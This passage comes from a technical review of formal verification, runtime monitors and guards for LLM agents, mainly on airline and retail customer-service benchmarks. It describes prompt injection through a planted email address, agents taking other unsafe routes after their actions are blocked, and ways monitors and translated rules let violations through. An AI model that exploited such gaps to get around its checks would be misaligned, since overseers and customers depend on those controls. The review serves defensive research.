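| With static verification | 10, 46% | 24, 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12, 50% | 22, 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 0, 60% | 0, 62% |

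Static verification removed three violations for each model, and the monitor removed nearly all the rest. Static verification left violations behind because a proof about a plan cannot prevent the model from departing from it. Gemini completed 62% of tasks both with and without the monitor, counting completions with violations, but without the monitor more than a third of those completions broke a rule.

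Static verification is still useful for rules about what must happen after a call. Toolathlon, for example, includes a rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor can detect a missing read only at the end of the run, when it is too late, whereas static verification can require the read on every path that completes the task. The ablation did not include Toolathlon, and the airline rules mostly specify what must happen before a call, which a monitor can enforce. The ablation also had no configuration that combined the monitor with an unverified plan, so it does not show how much the proof adds once a monitor is in place.

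Sub-plans made verification easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, and 48.5% passed at the first attempt. Without them, 38 of 60 passed within the limit, and 23.3% passed at the first attempt. The remaining failures with sub-plans were mostly syntax errors, which a retry can fix more easily than policy violations.

### Checking a translation of the plan

Soteria's model writes its plan in the verifier's input language. Many agents write plans in English, so some researchers use a language model to translate them. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) ask the model to produce a *Kripke structure*, a finite set of states with transitions between them and a list of the facts true in each state. Facts become true-or-false variables, and each action becomes a conditional update of those variables. An extra variable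 tracks progress through the plan so that the actions happen in order. The model also writes the goal as the LTL formula F(goal), or "eventually goal", and the model checker NuSMV tests whether it holds.

On a set of planning problems with known answers, GPT-5 with this method correctly judged 95.9% of plans as valid or invalid. That figure excludes the 6.9% of cases in which NuSMV could not read the model's output, and counting those as failures lowers it to about 89%. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.6% of the time and took about a third as long.

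So the formal step made the answers worse. Ramani and colleagues defend it because a direct verdict has no formal guarantee. But NuSMV proves only that the Kripke structure reaches the goal, so their guarantee applies to the plan only if the structure matches it. In some cases it did not, and the check still passed. The remaining advantage is that a person can inspect the structure and find the mistake. For planning problems that already have a correct PDDL description, a conventional plan checker gives the same kind of guarantee without assuming that a translation matches the plan.

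*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) involves the user in catching translation errors. The system plans everyday activities, such as a week's appointments. GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request and translates them into temporal logic and back into English, and the user is asked to confirm each one. The system also translates the plan into the language of the model checker PRISM. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 revises it, up to a total of three attempts.

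One test scenario is a version of the river-crossing puzzle. A family counsellor has to escort three people to another room one at a time, without leaving either of two quarrelling pairs alone together. One participant learned from the system's suggestions that the counsellor could bring somebody back, which solves the puzzle.

VeriPlan's sliders let users mark some rules as less strict, which makes the system less likely to check them. A pass therefore means that the translated plan satisfies the translated rules that the system selected. Users see the rules only in English, so they may not notice when a formula doesn't match its English description. For example, one of the paper's templates is meant to keep a robot cleaning until it finishes or its battery dies, but the printed formula lets the robot stop whenever its battery is not dead, so it may never clean at all.

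In the study, 12 people tried and rated four versions of the system. They found the full version significantly more useful and satisfying than a plain language model, and rated its output more highly. They rated a version that kept the model checker but didn't let users review the rules about as low as the plain language model, and five participants gave up on it after at most two attempts. This is decent evidence that people want to see and correct the rules. The study did not measure how many of the final plans were valid, so it provides little evidence about whether the verification worked.

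### Checking the program that will run

A proof about a plan is more useful if the agent cannot depart from the plan that was checked. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against *prompt injection*, is attractive mainly because it holds the agent to a fixed program. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model writes a short Python program from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted text and returns only data. An interpreter runs the program, and the first model does not choose actions along the way.

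CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) also checks the whole program before it starts. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, marking which tool the program calls at each point, which tools it has already called, and whether each input comes from a trusted source. The model checker nuXmv then tests the machine against rules written in CTL, a branching-time logic.

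For example, consider a program that reads the messages in a channel, has the second model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker could have posted a false address. The relevant rule is

AG (send message ⇒ trusted recipient)

where AG means "on every path, at every step". CaMeLoT marks the address as untrusted because it came from the second model, so the rule fails at the last line. nuXmv returns the path that leads there, and the first model gets a chance to repair the program. The rule fails even if no attacker is present, because the check happens before anyone has read the messages.

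CTL can also express duties that CaMeL's checks of single calls cannot. In a scenario about a company's security team, one rule requires that if the agent opens an incident ticket, then on every path it eventually resolves the incident or passes it to a specialist team. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules and seven bad programs, each breaking one of them. CaMeLoT caught all seven programs, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The comparison is unfair, as the paper acknowledges, because most of the rules were deliberately beyond what CaMeL can enforce, but it does show that CaMeLoT handles several kinds of rule.

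CaMeLoT and CaMeL overlap considerably on ordinary tasks. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies about tool calls. On 97 benchmark tasks without attacks, both systems let through 22 programs that failed to do what the user wanted. On the other 75 tasks, the systems agreed 59 times, and in 17 of those cases both blocked the program. CaMeLoT blocked it before any tool ran, which saves money and leaves nothing to undo. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL had information that exists only during the run, such as who can read a particular document, so CaMeLoT complements CaMeL rather than replacing it.

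The finite-state machine leaves out what the tools return and the conditions in "if" statements, so it treats every branch as possible. This keeps it small, and CaMeLoT is more likely to reject a safe program than to accept one that breaks a rule about the order of calls. But the rules can't depend on what a tool returned. The rule for "human approval before strong action" requires only that the program has requested approval before it disconnects a computer. The example of a safe program requests approval and then disconnects the computer without checking the reply. CaMeLoT could also prove that the airline's agent calls the flown-status tool before cancelling, but not that the result allowed the cancellation. Soteria can prove that, because its symbolic state includes results and guards.

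A program can obey every policy and still fail to do what the user asked. CaMeLoT can optionally derive extra rules from the user's request. For example, a rule might say that the program must still be able to change the password after checking for suspicious transactions. Claude Haiku 4.5 selects from ten fixed forms of rule, and ordinary code translates its selections into CTL. For 85 of the 97 tasks, the model identified exactly the right set of required changes.

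### Checking a fixed workflow

Developers often fix an agent's overall workflow in advance and let the language model choose between its branches. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts the graph of such a workflow from four popular frameworks, including LangGraph, and searches it for structural faults. In the paper's example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Tests with urgent emails would never reveal this, but a search of the graph immediately finds the dead end and returns the path to it.

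AgentProof turns each rule about order into a small automaton with a "violation" state. It then explores every reachable pair (v, q), where v is a step of the workflow and q is a state of the automaton. There are at most |V| · |Q| such pairs, so a workflow with 12 steps and an automaton with two states have at most 24. If no reachable pair contains the violation state, no path through the workflow graph violates the automaton's version of the rule, whatever the language model chooses at the branches.

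The automaton's version can be weaker than it looks. For example, the policy "deploy → F approve" is supposed to ensure that somebody approves a software deployment, but it requires approval *after* the deployment. The automaton also reports a violation only if a second deployment happens with no approval in between, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves passes. AgentProof's rule language has no past-time operators, so it can't directly express "never deploy before approval". A separate check of the graph can require every path to a sensitive tool to pass through a human review step, which is closer to what the policy needs.

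That check relies on the extractor to recognize human review steps. For LangGraph, the extractor looks for the word "human" in the step's name, so it would miss a step named "manager_approval" and wrongly count one named "humanize_text". In the evaluation, 5 of 18 workflows had structural defects and 10 had no human review. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and planted the defects, so these figures show that the tool finds such faults but don't measure how common they are.

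### Limits

Longer plans are harder to check, and how much harder depends on what the checker tracks. CaMeLoT records which tools the program has already called. With k tools, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about a billion for 30 tools. A program without branches produces only one combination per step, but each optional call to a new tool can double the number. Model checkers such as nuXmv can often, but not always, handle many states at once.

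AgentProof limits the number of cases it must check by ignoring data and checking one rule at a time. Fifteen rules with three states each need at most 45 pairs per workflow step, whereas a single automaton for all 15 could need 3¹⁵ states, or about 14 million. In Soteria, branches that rejoin share a formula, so the number of formulas grows only with the number of states in the plan, but the formulas get longer. Dafny has ten seconds per state, and anything it cannot prove in that time stays unproved. The most promising remedy so far is to use sub-plans, similar to the segments Dantas and colleagues suggest, provided that their contracts include everything the rules depend on.

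Many tasks also can't be fully planned at the start. An agent fixing a bug doesn't know which file to change until it has read the code. Soteria handles some of these cases by letting a plan pass sub-questions to the language model. For example, the model may choose which flights to book, provided that it picks at least one and each has enough seats. The proof then covers the number of seats but not whether the flights suit the customer.

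Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer. But the verifier starts each plan with empty logs, so the static check doesn't cover calls from earlier in the conversation. If a rule limited the total compensation for one customer, two plans could each pass and together exceed the limit. The monitor would have to catch this, since it keeps the whole trace. AgentProof's guarantee no longer holds if the workflow changes during the run, unless somebody checks the new graph.

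Finally, the tools may not behave as their contracts specify. Soteria's monitor stops the run if, say, the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active. This prevents further steps based on a false assumption, but it can't reverse what the tool has already done or detect a false result that satisfies the postcondition. A tool can also complete an action without reporting it. When a call times out, Soteria returns the error to the model, which may try again. If the call was a refund that had gone through, a successful retry gives the customer the money twice, but the trace contains only one completed refund.

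## Does blocking unsafe actions still let the agent finish its task?

An agent can usually still finish its task if the checker is accurate and the agent can try something else after a block. In the best-known study that suggests otherwise, a 2026 study of the "verifier tax", agents almost never finished a task without breaking a rule, but they did no better without a checker.

*Action-level safety*, the share of unsafe actions that the checker blocks, is easy to confuse with *safe success*, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule. Suppose an airline's agent gets ten requests and proposes two forbidden calls on each. The checker blocks 18 of the 20, so action-level safety is 90%. The other two calls get through on separate tasks, and the agent completes both tasks but breaks a rule in each. On seven of the remaining eight tasks, it repeats the blocked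 calls until it runs out of turns. On the last one, it finds a permitted way to do what the customer asked. The agent completes three of the ten tasks, but only one without breaking a rule, so safe success is 10%.

### The study behind the "verifier tax"

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Sah and colleagues then separately audited each trace for missing identity checks, missing customer consent, and breaches of data integrity.

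In the simplest setup, the model acted directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and verified each proposed action, and one of these verifiers had the policy's rules in its prompt. When an action was rejected, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway. Three runs of every task gave 2,970 episodes in total.

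| Model and tasks | Success: no verifier / policy verifier | Safe success: no verifier / policy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that verification intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings because agents took other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential empirical finding in their review, though they note that it rests on one study.

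Safe success stayed level or rose slightly with the verifier. The table therefore doesn't show that blocking ruins tasks the agent would otherwise have completed safely, though there were hardly any such tasks to ruin. The study does establish a computational drawback, since the setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The 94% figure is also hard to reconcile with the audit. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where the audit found data integrity breaches in 93.7% of episodes. A third of the audited episodes had no verifier. Even if all of those contained a breach, more than 90% of the episodes with a verifier must have contained one too. The verifier was clearly missing the most common kind of violation, so the 94% figure can hardly include it.

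Rejections alone did not lower the success rate much. Episodes with a rejection but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. Most of the successes in both groups were unsafe. But agents rarely recovered from repeated rejections for the same reason. Only one of the 28 episodes with three such rejections in a row succeeded.

### Blocks that turn failures into successes

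Blocking an action can help the agent complete its task when the correct outcome is a refusal. In one of Sah and colleagues' episodes, a customer claims to have booked ten hours ago and wants a full refund. The agent starts to process it, although the record shows that the booking is older and doesn't qualify. The verifier rejects the refund, the agent explains the policy and offers a transfer to a human, and the benchmark gives full credit.

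Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how often this helps, using the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They wrote four *gates*, short programs that compare a proposed call with the database and either allow it or return a reason for refusing. One gate blocks a cancellation if the fare, booking time, insurance or flights already flown make the booking ineligible. With GPT-4o-mini, the gates raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

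The gates helped because in 78% of the agent's failures, the database was wrong at the end but no tool had reported an error, so the agent had no reason to change course. Almost all the clear improvement came on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In retail, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, extra gates brought no improvement.

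The agent doesn't always recover from a block, however. On one airline task, it kept running into the same gate and failed all five times. Gates can also block correct calls. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which appear in the correct solution. Reddy and colleagues didn't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of telling the agent why, so some of the gain may come from the explanation.

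*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. One example rule is triggered when an agent is about to transfer money, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider.

In a simulated home, an agent without rules carried out many hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With AgentSpec, it carried out none across ten hazard categories, while its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. That loss is small, but stopping is always the right response to a hazardous task. A customer service agent often has the harder job of finding a permitted way to finish its task after a block.

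AgentSpec intercepted more than 90% of unsafe programs from a code-writing agent, but it also flagged some harmless ones. The researchers inspected 333 flagged programs as a user would and let 58 of them run. A rule that stopped the agent without this inspection would have blocked those 58 too.

### Checking calls with a solver

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, handles rules about the order of calls and tries to get a compliant call from the model whenever it rejects one:

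1. It translates the rules Ψ and the trace so far τ into first-order logic.
2. When the model proposes a call c, it asks the solver Z3 whether the formula "the trace begins with τ followed by c, and Ψ holds" is satisfiable. In other words, could some continuation of this run still obey every rule?
3. If so, the call runs. If not, or if the solver can't tell, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.
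4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the model gets an error message.

For an open-weight model, Agent-C rewinds to the start of the tool's name and samples again, with penalties that make the same violation less likely. A closed model doesn't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts it again instead. In both cases, the language model produces the replacement, and the solver only checks whether it is acceptable.

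In one retail task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera, and the agent immediately tries to look up the order. The rule requires a successful earlier identity check that matches the order's owner. Nothing the agent does next can add an earlier check, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Agent-C rejects the lookup and steers the model towards identifying the customer first.

The central theorem is that if a trace can still satisfy the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the longer trace can still satisfy them too. The proof is short, because the algorithm returns a proposed call only after the solver has accepted it. (The error message counts as a call as well, but no rule mentions it.)

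With GPT-5, Agent-C raised conformance from 83.7% to 100%, and safe success, which the paper calls utility, from 66.1% to 70.6%. These overall figures seem to include 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something forbidden. Safe success also rose modestly on ordinary tasks, from 71.0% to 73.6% in retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% for the airline.

The comparison between different guards is more informative, because the model and the tasks stay the same. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks:

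| Guard | Retail: conformance, safe success | Airline: conformance, safe success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7%, 25.5% | 35.3%, 17.3% |
| DynaGuard, a language-model judge | 77.1%, 9.6% | 69.4%, 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1%, 37.4% | 79.3%, 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100%, 53.3% | 100%, 35.8% |

In retail, the language-model judge cut safe success by more than half, while both rule-based guards raised it. Two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern. The judge probably rejected many permitted calls as well as forbidden ones. It was the only type of guard in these tests that greatly reduced safe success, though it did not do so on the airline tasks.

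In *VerAct*, Nguyen also found that language models are poor checkers. Performance fell by 41% when models verified their own actions, mainly because they got confused about time or made arithmetic mistakes. VerAct therefore lets the language model propose actions and uses a symbolic program to check them and enforce constraints such as medication limits. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, it reached 80.1% success with no violations, compared with 15.4% success for guardrails made of generated code.

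### Stopping the agent or asking it to reconsider

A rule that blocks only the final unsafe step may act too late for the agent to recover. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) tries to forecast violations instead. It describes each moment of a run with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it estimates how often one combination of facts follows another. These estimates form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

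Suppose the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen. At each step it turns the stove off with probability 0.6, stays with probability 0.3, and leaves with probability 0.1. Once away, it returns with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays away too long, which is the violation. Let u be the probability of an eventual violation from the kitchen, and v the probability from outside. If turning off the stove ends the danger, then

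u = 0.3u + 0.1v

v = 0.3 + 0.7u

The solution is u ≈ 0.05 and v ≈ 0.33. The probability of staying safe is therefore about 95% in the kitchen and 67% outside. A monitor that intervenes when this probability falls below 70% would do so as soon as the agent left the kitchen.

The ProbGuard researchers tested this on household tasks with an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt, explaining the risk:

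| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

This is the clearest evidence that how a system responds to a predicted violation matters. At the same threshold, agents completed more than four times as many tasks when they were warned as when they were stopped. Warning at a threshold of 0.9 also led to about half as many unsafe outcomes as stopping at 0.3, with nearly the same completion rate. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* makes a similar case for robots, using a checker that explains why a plan is unsafe so that the model can repair it. But a model can ignore a warning, and 14.1% of outcomes were still unsafe with warnings. A sensible design would warn early and still block the forbidden action if the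 agent attempts it.

The forecasts are rough. ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 runs, but a guarantee that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence, would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for these tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. In separate tests with a self-driving system that uses no language model, a threshold of 0.3 gave up to 15.8 seconds of warning and no false alarms. At 0.7, the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run.

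### Why the verifier-tax results look so different

Small model size is only part of the explanation. Qwen3-8B is smaller than either model Sah and colleagues used, yet Agent-C raised its safe success on τ-bench's retail tasks from 11.3% to 42.1%. So a small model can recover from having its actions blocked, at least when an exact checker does the blocking.

The definition of a violation probably matters more. Sah and colleagues audited for breaches that their verifier missed. Agent-C's evaluation, like Soteria's, measures how well the agent follows the policies that the monitor enforces, so a task completed under the monitor will normally count as safe. An audit for data integrity might have lowered Agent-C's 42.1% as well. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing the language model's judgement with a program that tracks where each identifier came from.

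Nobody has yet run the same agents under one independent audit while varying only the checker and its response to a violation. Until someone does, the verifier tax is best understood as a warning about inaccurate checkers and incomplete rules rather than a general consequence of blocking.

### What a monitor cannot force an agent to do

A monitor's basic power is to refuse a call. That is enough to enforce "never cancel before a clean flown-status check", because any violation has a first offending call, which the monitor can refuse. It isn't enough to enforce a liveness property such as "every customer with a right to a refund eventually gets one", because no single call breaks that rule and refusing calls doesn't issue refunds.

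Agent-C's "After" rules can require, for example, that an agent later close any file it opens. The solver has to let the agent open the file, since the agent may still close it. If the model tries to end the run with the file open, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error, but the file stays open. The theorem about whole runs covers only runs that end without this error mark.

The solver can also accept a step that leads to a dead end. For example, an airline might require a refund after every cancellation and a manager's approval before every refund. The solver accepts the cancellation because the manager might approve the refund. If the manager then refuses, the agent has already cancelled and can't issue the refund without breaking a rule. Requiring approval before the cancellation would prevent this, but only if someone foresees the problem and adds that rule.

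Adding a deadline makes the problem easier to detect. One traffic rule in the ProbGuard tests requires a car to move within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear. The monitor starts a countdown when the light changes and records a violation if the countdown runs out. The deadline makes the rule a safety property, but blocking the car's other actions still won't make it move.

The monitor can enforce such a duty only if it can act. AgentSpec's predefined actions allow this, and they work well when the remedy is always the same, such as turning off a stove. A refund, however, requires the right amount, the right payment method and a working payment tool, so a monitor that could issue one would be doing that part of the agent's job.

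## How do we know that the formal rules say what people meant?

A monitor can block every call that breaks a rule and still let the agent do harm if the rule doesn't match what people meant. No proof can rule this out, because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads and in ordinary language. Researchers can only make a mismatch less likely and easier to notice.

Suppose an airline's policy includes the sentence "A manager must approve every refund." A language model might translate it as

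G (refund(r) → once approve(r))

Whenever the agent refunds reservation r, a manager has already approved a refund for r. This looks right, but consider the following run:

1. A manager approves a $200 refund for RES123.
2. The agent refunds $200.
3. The customer writes again, and the agent refunds another $200.

Both refunds come after an approval, so the trace satisfies the formula. A verifier can correctly prove that a plan with both refunds obeys the rule. The monitor allows both calls, and an evaluation that uses the same formula counts the run as compliant. The airline has lost $200, and its staff have a valid proof that the agent followed the rules. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. It can be worse than having no proof, because people who trust the proof may stop looking for errors.

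A better formula is

G (refund(r) → previous (¬refund(r) since approve(r)))

"Previous" refers to the step just before, and "p since q" means that q happened at some point and p has held at every step after it. At step 3 the agent has already made a refund since the approval, so the formula rejects the trace. But it would still accept a $2,000 refund after a manager approved $200, because it doesn't include the amount, and someone has to think of each missing case like this one.

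### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

A formula is *syntactically valid* if a parser can read it, and *semantically correct* if it accepts exactly the traces that people meant to allow. To measure semantic correctness, researchers need a reference formula that they treat as right. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts a translation as correct if exactly the same traces satisfy it and the reference formula, even if the two look different, and checks this with software.

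The GPT-4o scores cited earlier, 96.1% for syntax and 24.8% for meaning, come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models turn English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. A program converted each model's answer and the reference answer into graphs, added every fact that must hold whenever the goal is met, and looked for a matching of objects that made the two graphs identical.

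A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but finding a plan doesn't show that the translation is right. In the delivery example, if the model wrote the goal as "truck at London" instead of "package at London", a planner would find a valid plan that leaves the package in Paris.

Extra training on the task helped only somewhat, and the best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. The models often declared object types that the supplied domain file did not use, probably because other versions of the same domain do. Scores rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations, so many of the errors were not misreadings of the English.

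More recent results are very mixed. *LTLGuard* (2026), *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *NeuroSTAR* (2026) all translate English into temporal logic, and the table lists their results alongside two for PDDL.

| Work | Translator | Output | Valid | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | PDDL problems | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with a grammar and retrieved examples | LTL | 92.8% | 38.5% |
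| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Its own system, with a grammar and automatic repair | LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Balyo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | PDDL goals | – | 96% |
| *NeuroSTAR* | Several generators, compared using automata | LTL for finite traces | – | 96.4% and 100% on two datasets |

The tests differ too much for this table to show a trend. Balyo and colleagues asked only for goals, in a setting with a fixed vocabulary. NeuroSTAR first removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. That makes its high scores less impressive, but also suggests that some "errors" in earlier studies were faults in the benchmarks. The low scores come from small models or models that developers have since replaced. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 15% on NeuroNL2LTL's test, even with five worked examples in the prompt.

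The table does show that grammars and repair loops have mostly solved syntax but not meaning. Simple checks of meaning don't help much either. In the NeuroNL2LTL test, 86.2% of outputs were valid, satisfiable and non-trivial, so at most a third of the formulas that passed all three checks were correct. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar filter for agents' policies, in which a program checks the syntax and looks for contradictions while a language model judges the meaning. The first refund formula would pass the program's checks, so only the language model could reject it.

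Some rules are hard to translate because the formal vocabulary lacks terms for what they mention. When NeuroSTAR's researchers tried to formalize driving laws, the main obstacle was that the available basic facts didn't cover what the laws mention. An airline would have the same trouble with a rule about bereavement if none of its tools recorded deaths. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports a related weakness in older translation systems, which needed someone to first replace the phrases in a sentence with the right symbols.

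Even 96% accuracy is not high enough to skip a review, because at that rate about four of the 98 formulas in Soteria's evaluation would be wrong.

### Comparing several translations

One way to detect a wrong translation is to make several and compare them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), an Amazon Web Services product that does this for chatbots' answers about written policies. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules. Three language models then separately translate the chatbot's answer into a premise and a conclusion. ARc approves the answer only if all three translations agree in meaning and a solver proves that the conclusion follows from the premise and the rules.

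In one example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off, or 25% if they pay partly with credits, and any discount adds a $10 fee. A $1 credit costs 60 cents. Visitors buy credits in multiples of five and can use them for up to half the admission. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". The chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough, and two Claude models judged this answer valid. The visit costs $35.75 without credits, but ARc's solver found that it costs $35.34 with 15 credits, which the senior can afford.

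The verdict that the chatbot was wrong depends on taking "final expense" to mean the money the visitor actually spends. If the park instead taxes the discounted admission of $38.13, the same visit costs $35.94 and the chatbot was right. ARc would not detect this misreading even if all three translations of the answer were perfect, because it checks them against a single translation of the policy.

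An and colleagues tested ARc on 1,689 decisions about whether an answer follows from a document, using policy translations that nobody had corrected:

| Method | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| ARc, three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 366 | 30 |

They report this as 99.4% "soundness" for ARc with three translations. Soundness here is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, of which there were 10, so a system that rejected everything would score 100%. Of the 179 answers that ARc approved, about one in 18 was wrong, compared with about one in 13 for the language-model judges. Requiring the translations to agree therefore reduces wrong approvals, but it also rejects 85% of the correct answers. An and colleagues defend this trade-off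 for regulated industries, where a rejected answer can be revised or sent to a member of staff.

Agreement among translators is also a weak guide, because several can make the same mistake. For example, three models could all write the first refund formula. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) found that choosing the most common meaning among many candidate formulas gave an unsafe rule in 5 of 20 cases that experts judged.

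Their alternative starts from the fact that a rule can be safe without exactly matching what people intended. A rule that a monitor enforces is safe if it is at least as strict as the intention, and an assumption that a proof relies on is safe if it claims no more than is true. Their method therefore uses a solver to order the candidates by logical strength and asks a language model only about the differences between them.

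In the refund example, every run that satisfies the better formula also satisfies the first one, so the better formula is stronger. The extra runs that the first formula accepts have a second refund and no new approval. The method would use a language model to check whether all of these extra runs still comply with "A manager must approve every refund." If the answer is no, the method would keep the stronger formula.

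Acar and Goldweber prove that if every "yes" from the language model is right, the selected rule is safe, even if the candidates are bad. A mistaken "no" only makes the rule stricter than necessary. In the 20 cases judged by experts, the method never chose an unsafe rule. When the same language model judged each whole formula separately, without the ordering, it accepted an unsafe one in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%.

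This is an improvement, but the theorem depends on an unprovable assumption about a language model. Among 152 further statements, a language model flagged suspicious selections, and the researchers confirmed that three were unsafe. They did not inspect the unflagged selections, so there may be more unsafe ones.

### Asking, reading and testing

Sometimes comparison can't reveal the right meaning because the policy itself is unclear. An and colleagues examined Ryanair's refund policy, under which passengers may get a refund if their flight's departure is delayed by at least five hours. It is unclear whether this applies to passengers who waited and then flew, or what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it, and only the airline can settle these questions.

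Formal tools can at least identify what to ask people about their intended meaning. When translations disagree, ARc shows two of them and a case they treat differently, much as Dantas and colleagues suggest. Acar and Goldweber's method goes further by producing a formula that covers all the situations the candidate translations leave undecided. Showing someone a specific situation is more useful than giving them a confidence score, since a manager who sees a second refund with no new approval can immediately decide whether it should be allowed. Neither study measured how often people answer such questions correctly.

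The most direct remedy is for a person to read every rule. ARc can display the rules in English, using fixed templates instead of a language model, which could introduce new mistakes. The Ryanair policy says that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and the translation had turned this into a rule without exceptions. A later part of the policy grants refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. ARc reported that the two rules contradict each other for such passengers, and a person could then add the exception.

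After several hours of this work, ARc's correct approvals on 62 test statements rose from 11 to 20, and its wrong approvals fell from two to zero. An improvement is plausible, but two errors are too few to establish much, and the researchers had used some of the tests while revising the rules. Reading all the rules also becomes impractical for long policies, such as a 274-page document that produced 1,467 rules.

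People can also test a formula on traces whose verdict they already know. The two-refund run is a good test of the refund formula, but the airline has to think of it. ARc's solver can generate scenarios from the rules for a person to judge whether each verdict is right, so people have to think of fewer tests themselves. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* automates more of this by having a language model write concrete examples of the problem and a solver check that the formal version agrees with them. However, if the model misinterprets the policy, its examples may contain the same mistake.

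*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies a similar idea to software. An AI writes tests, proofs show that the specification fits those tests, and a user reviews the result. According to the paper, this is not end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally proved that the translations are right.

The best combination of these remedies for an agent's policy is probably to have a solver find cases where plausible formulas disagree and have a person who knows the policy decide them. This uses people's time where it matters most, but it misses any case that all the formulas get wrong in the same way.

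### Guaranteed Safe AI and the model of the world

Even a proof about a formula with exactly the intended meaning relies on the airline's tools behaving as their contracts describe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, face the same problem on a much larger scale. They want AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees, which would have three components:

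- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model allows.

The evidence might be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where its builders are unsure, the model should allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

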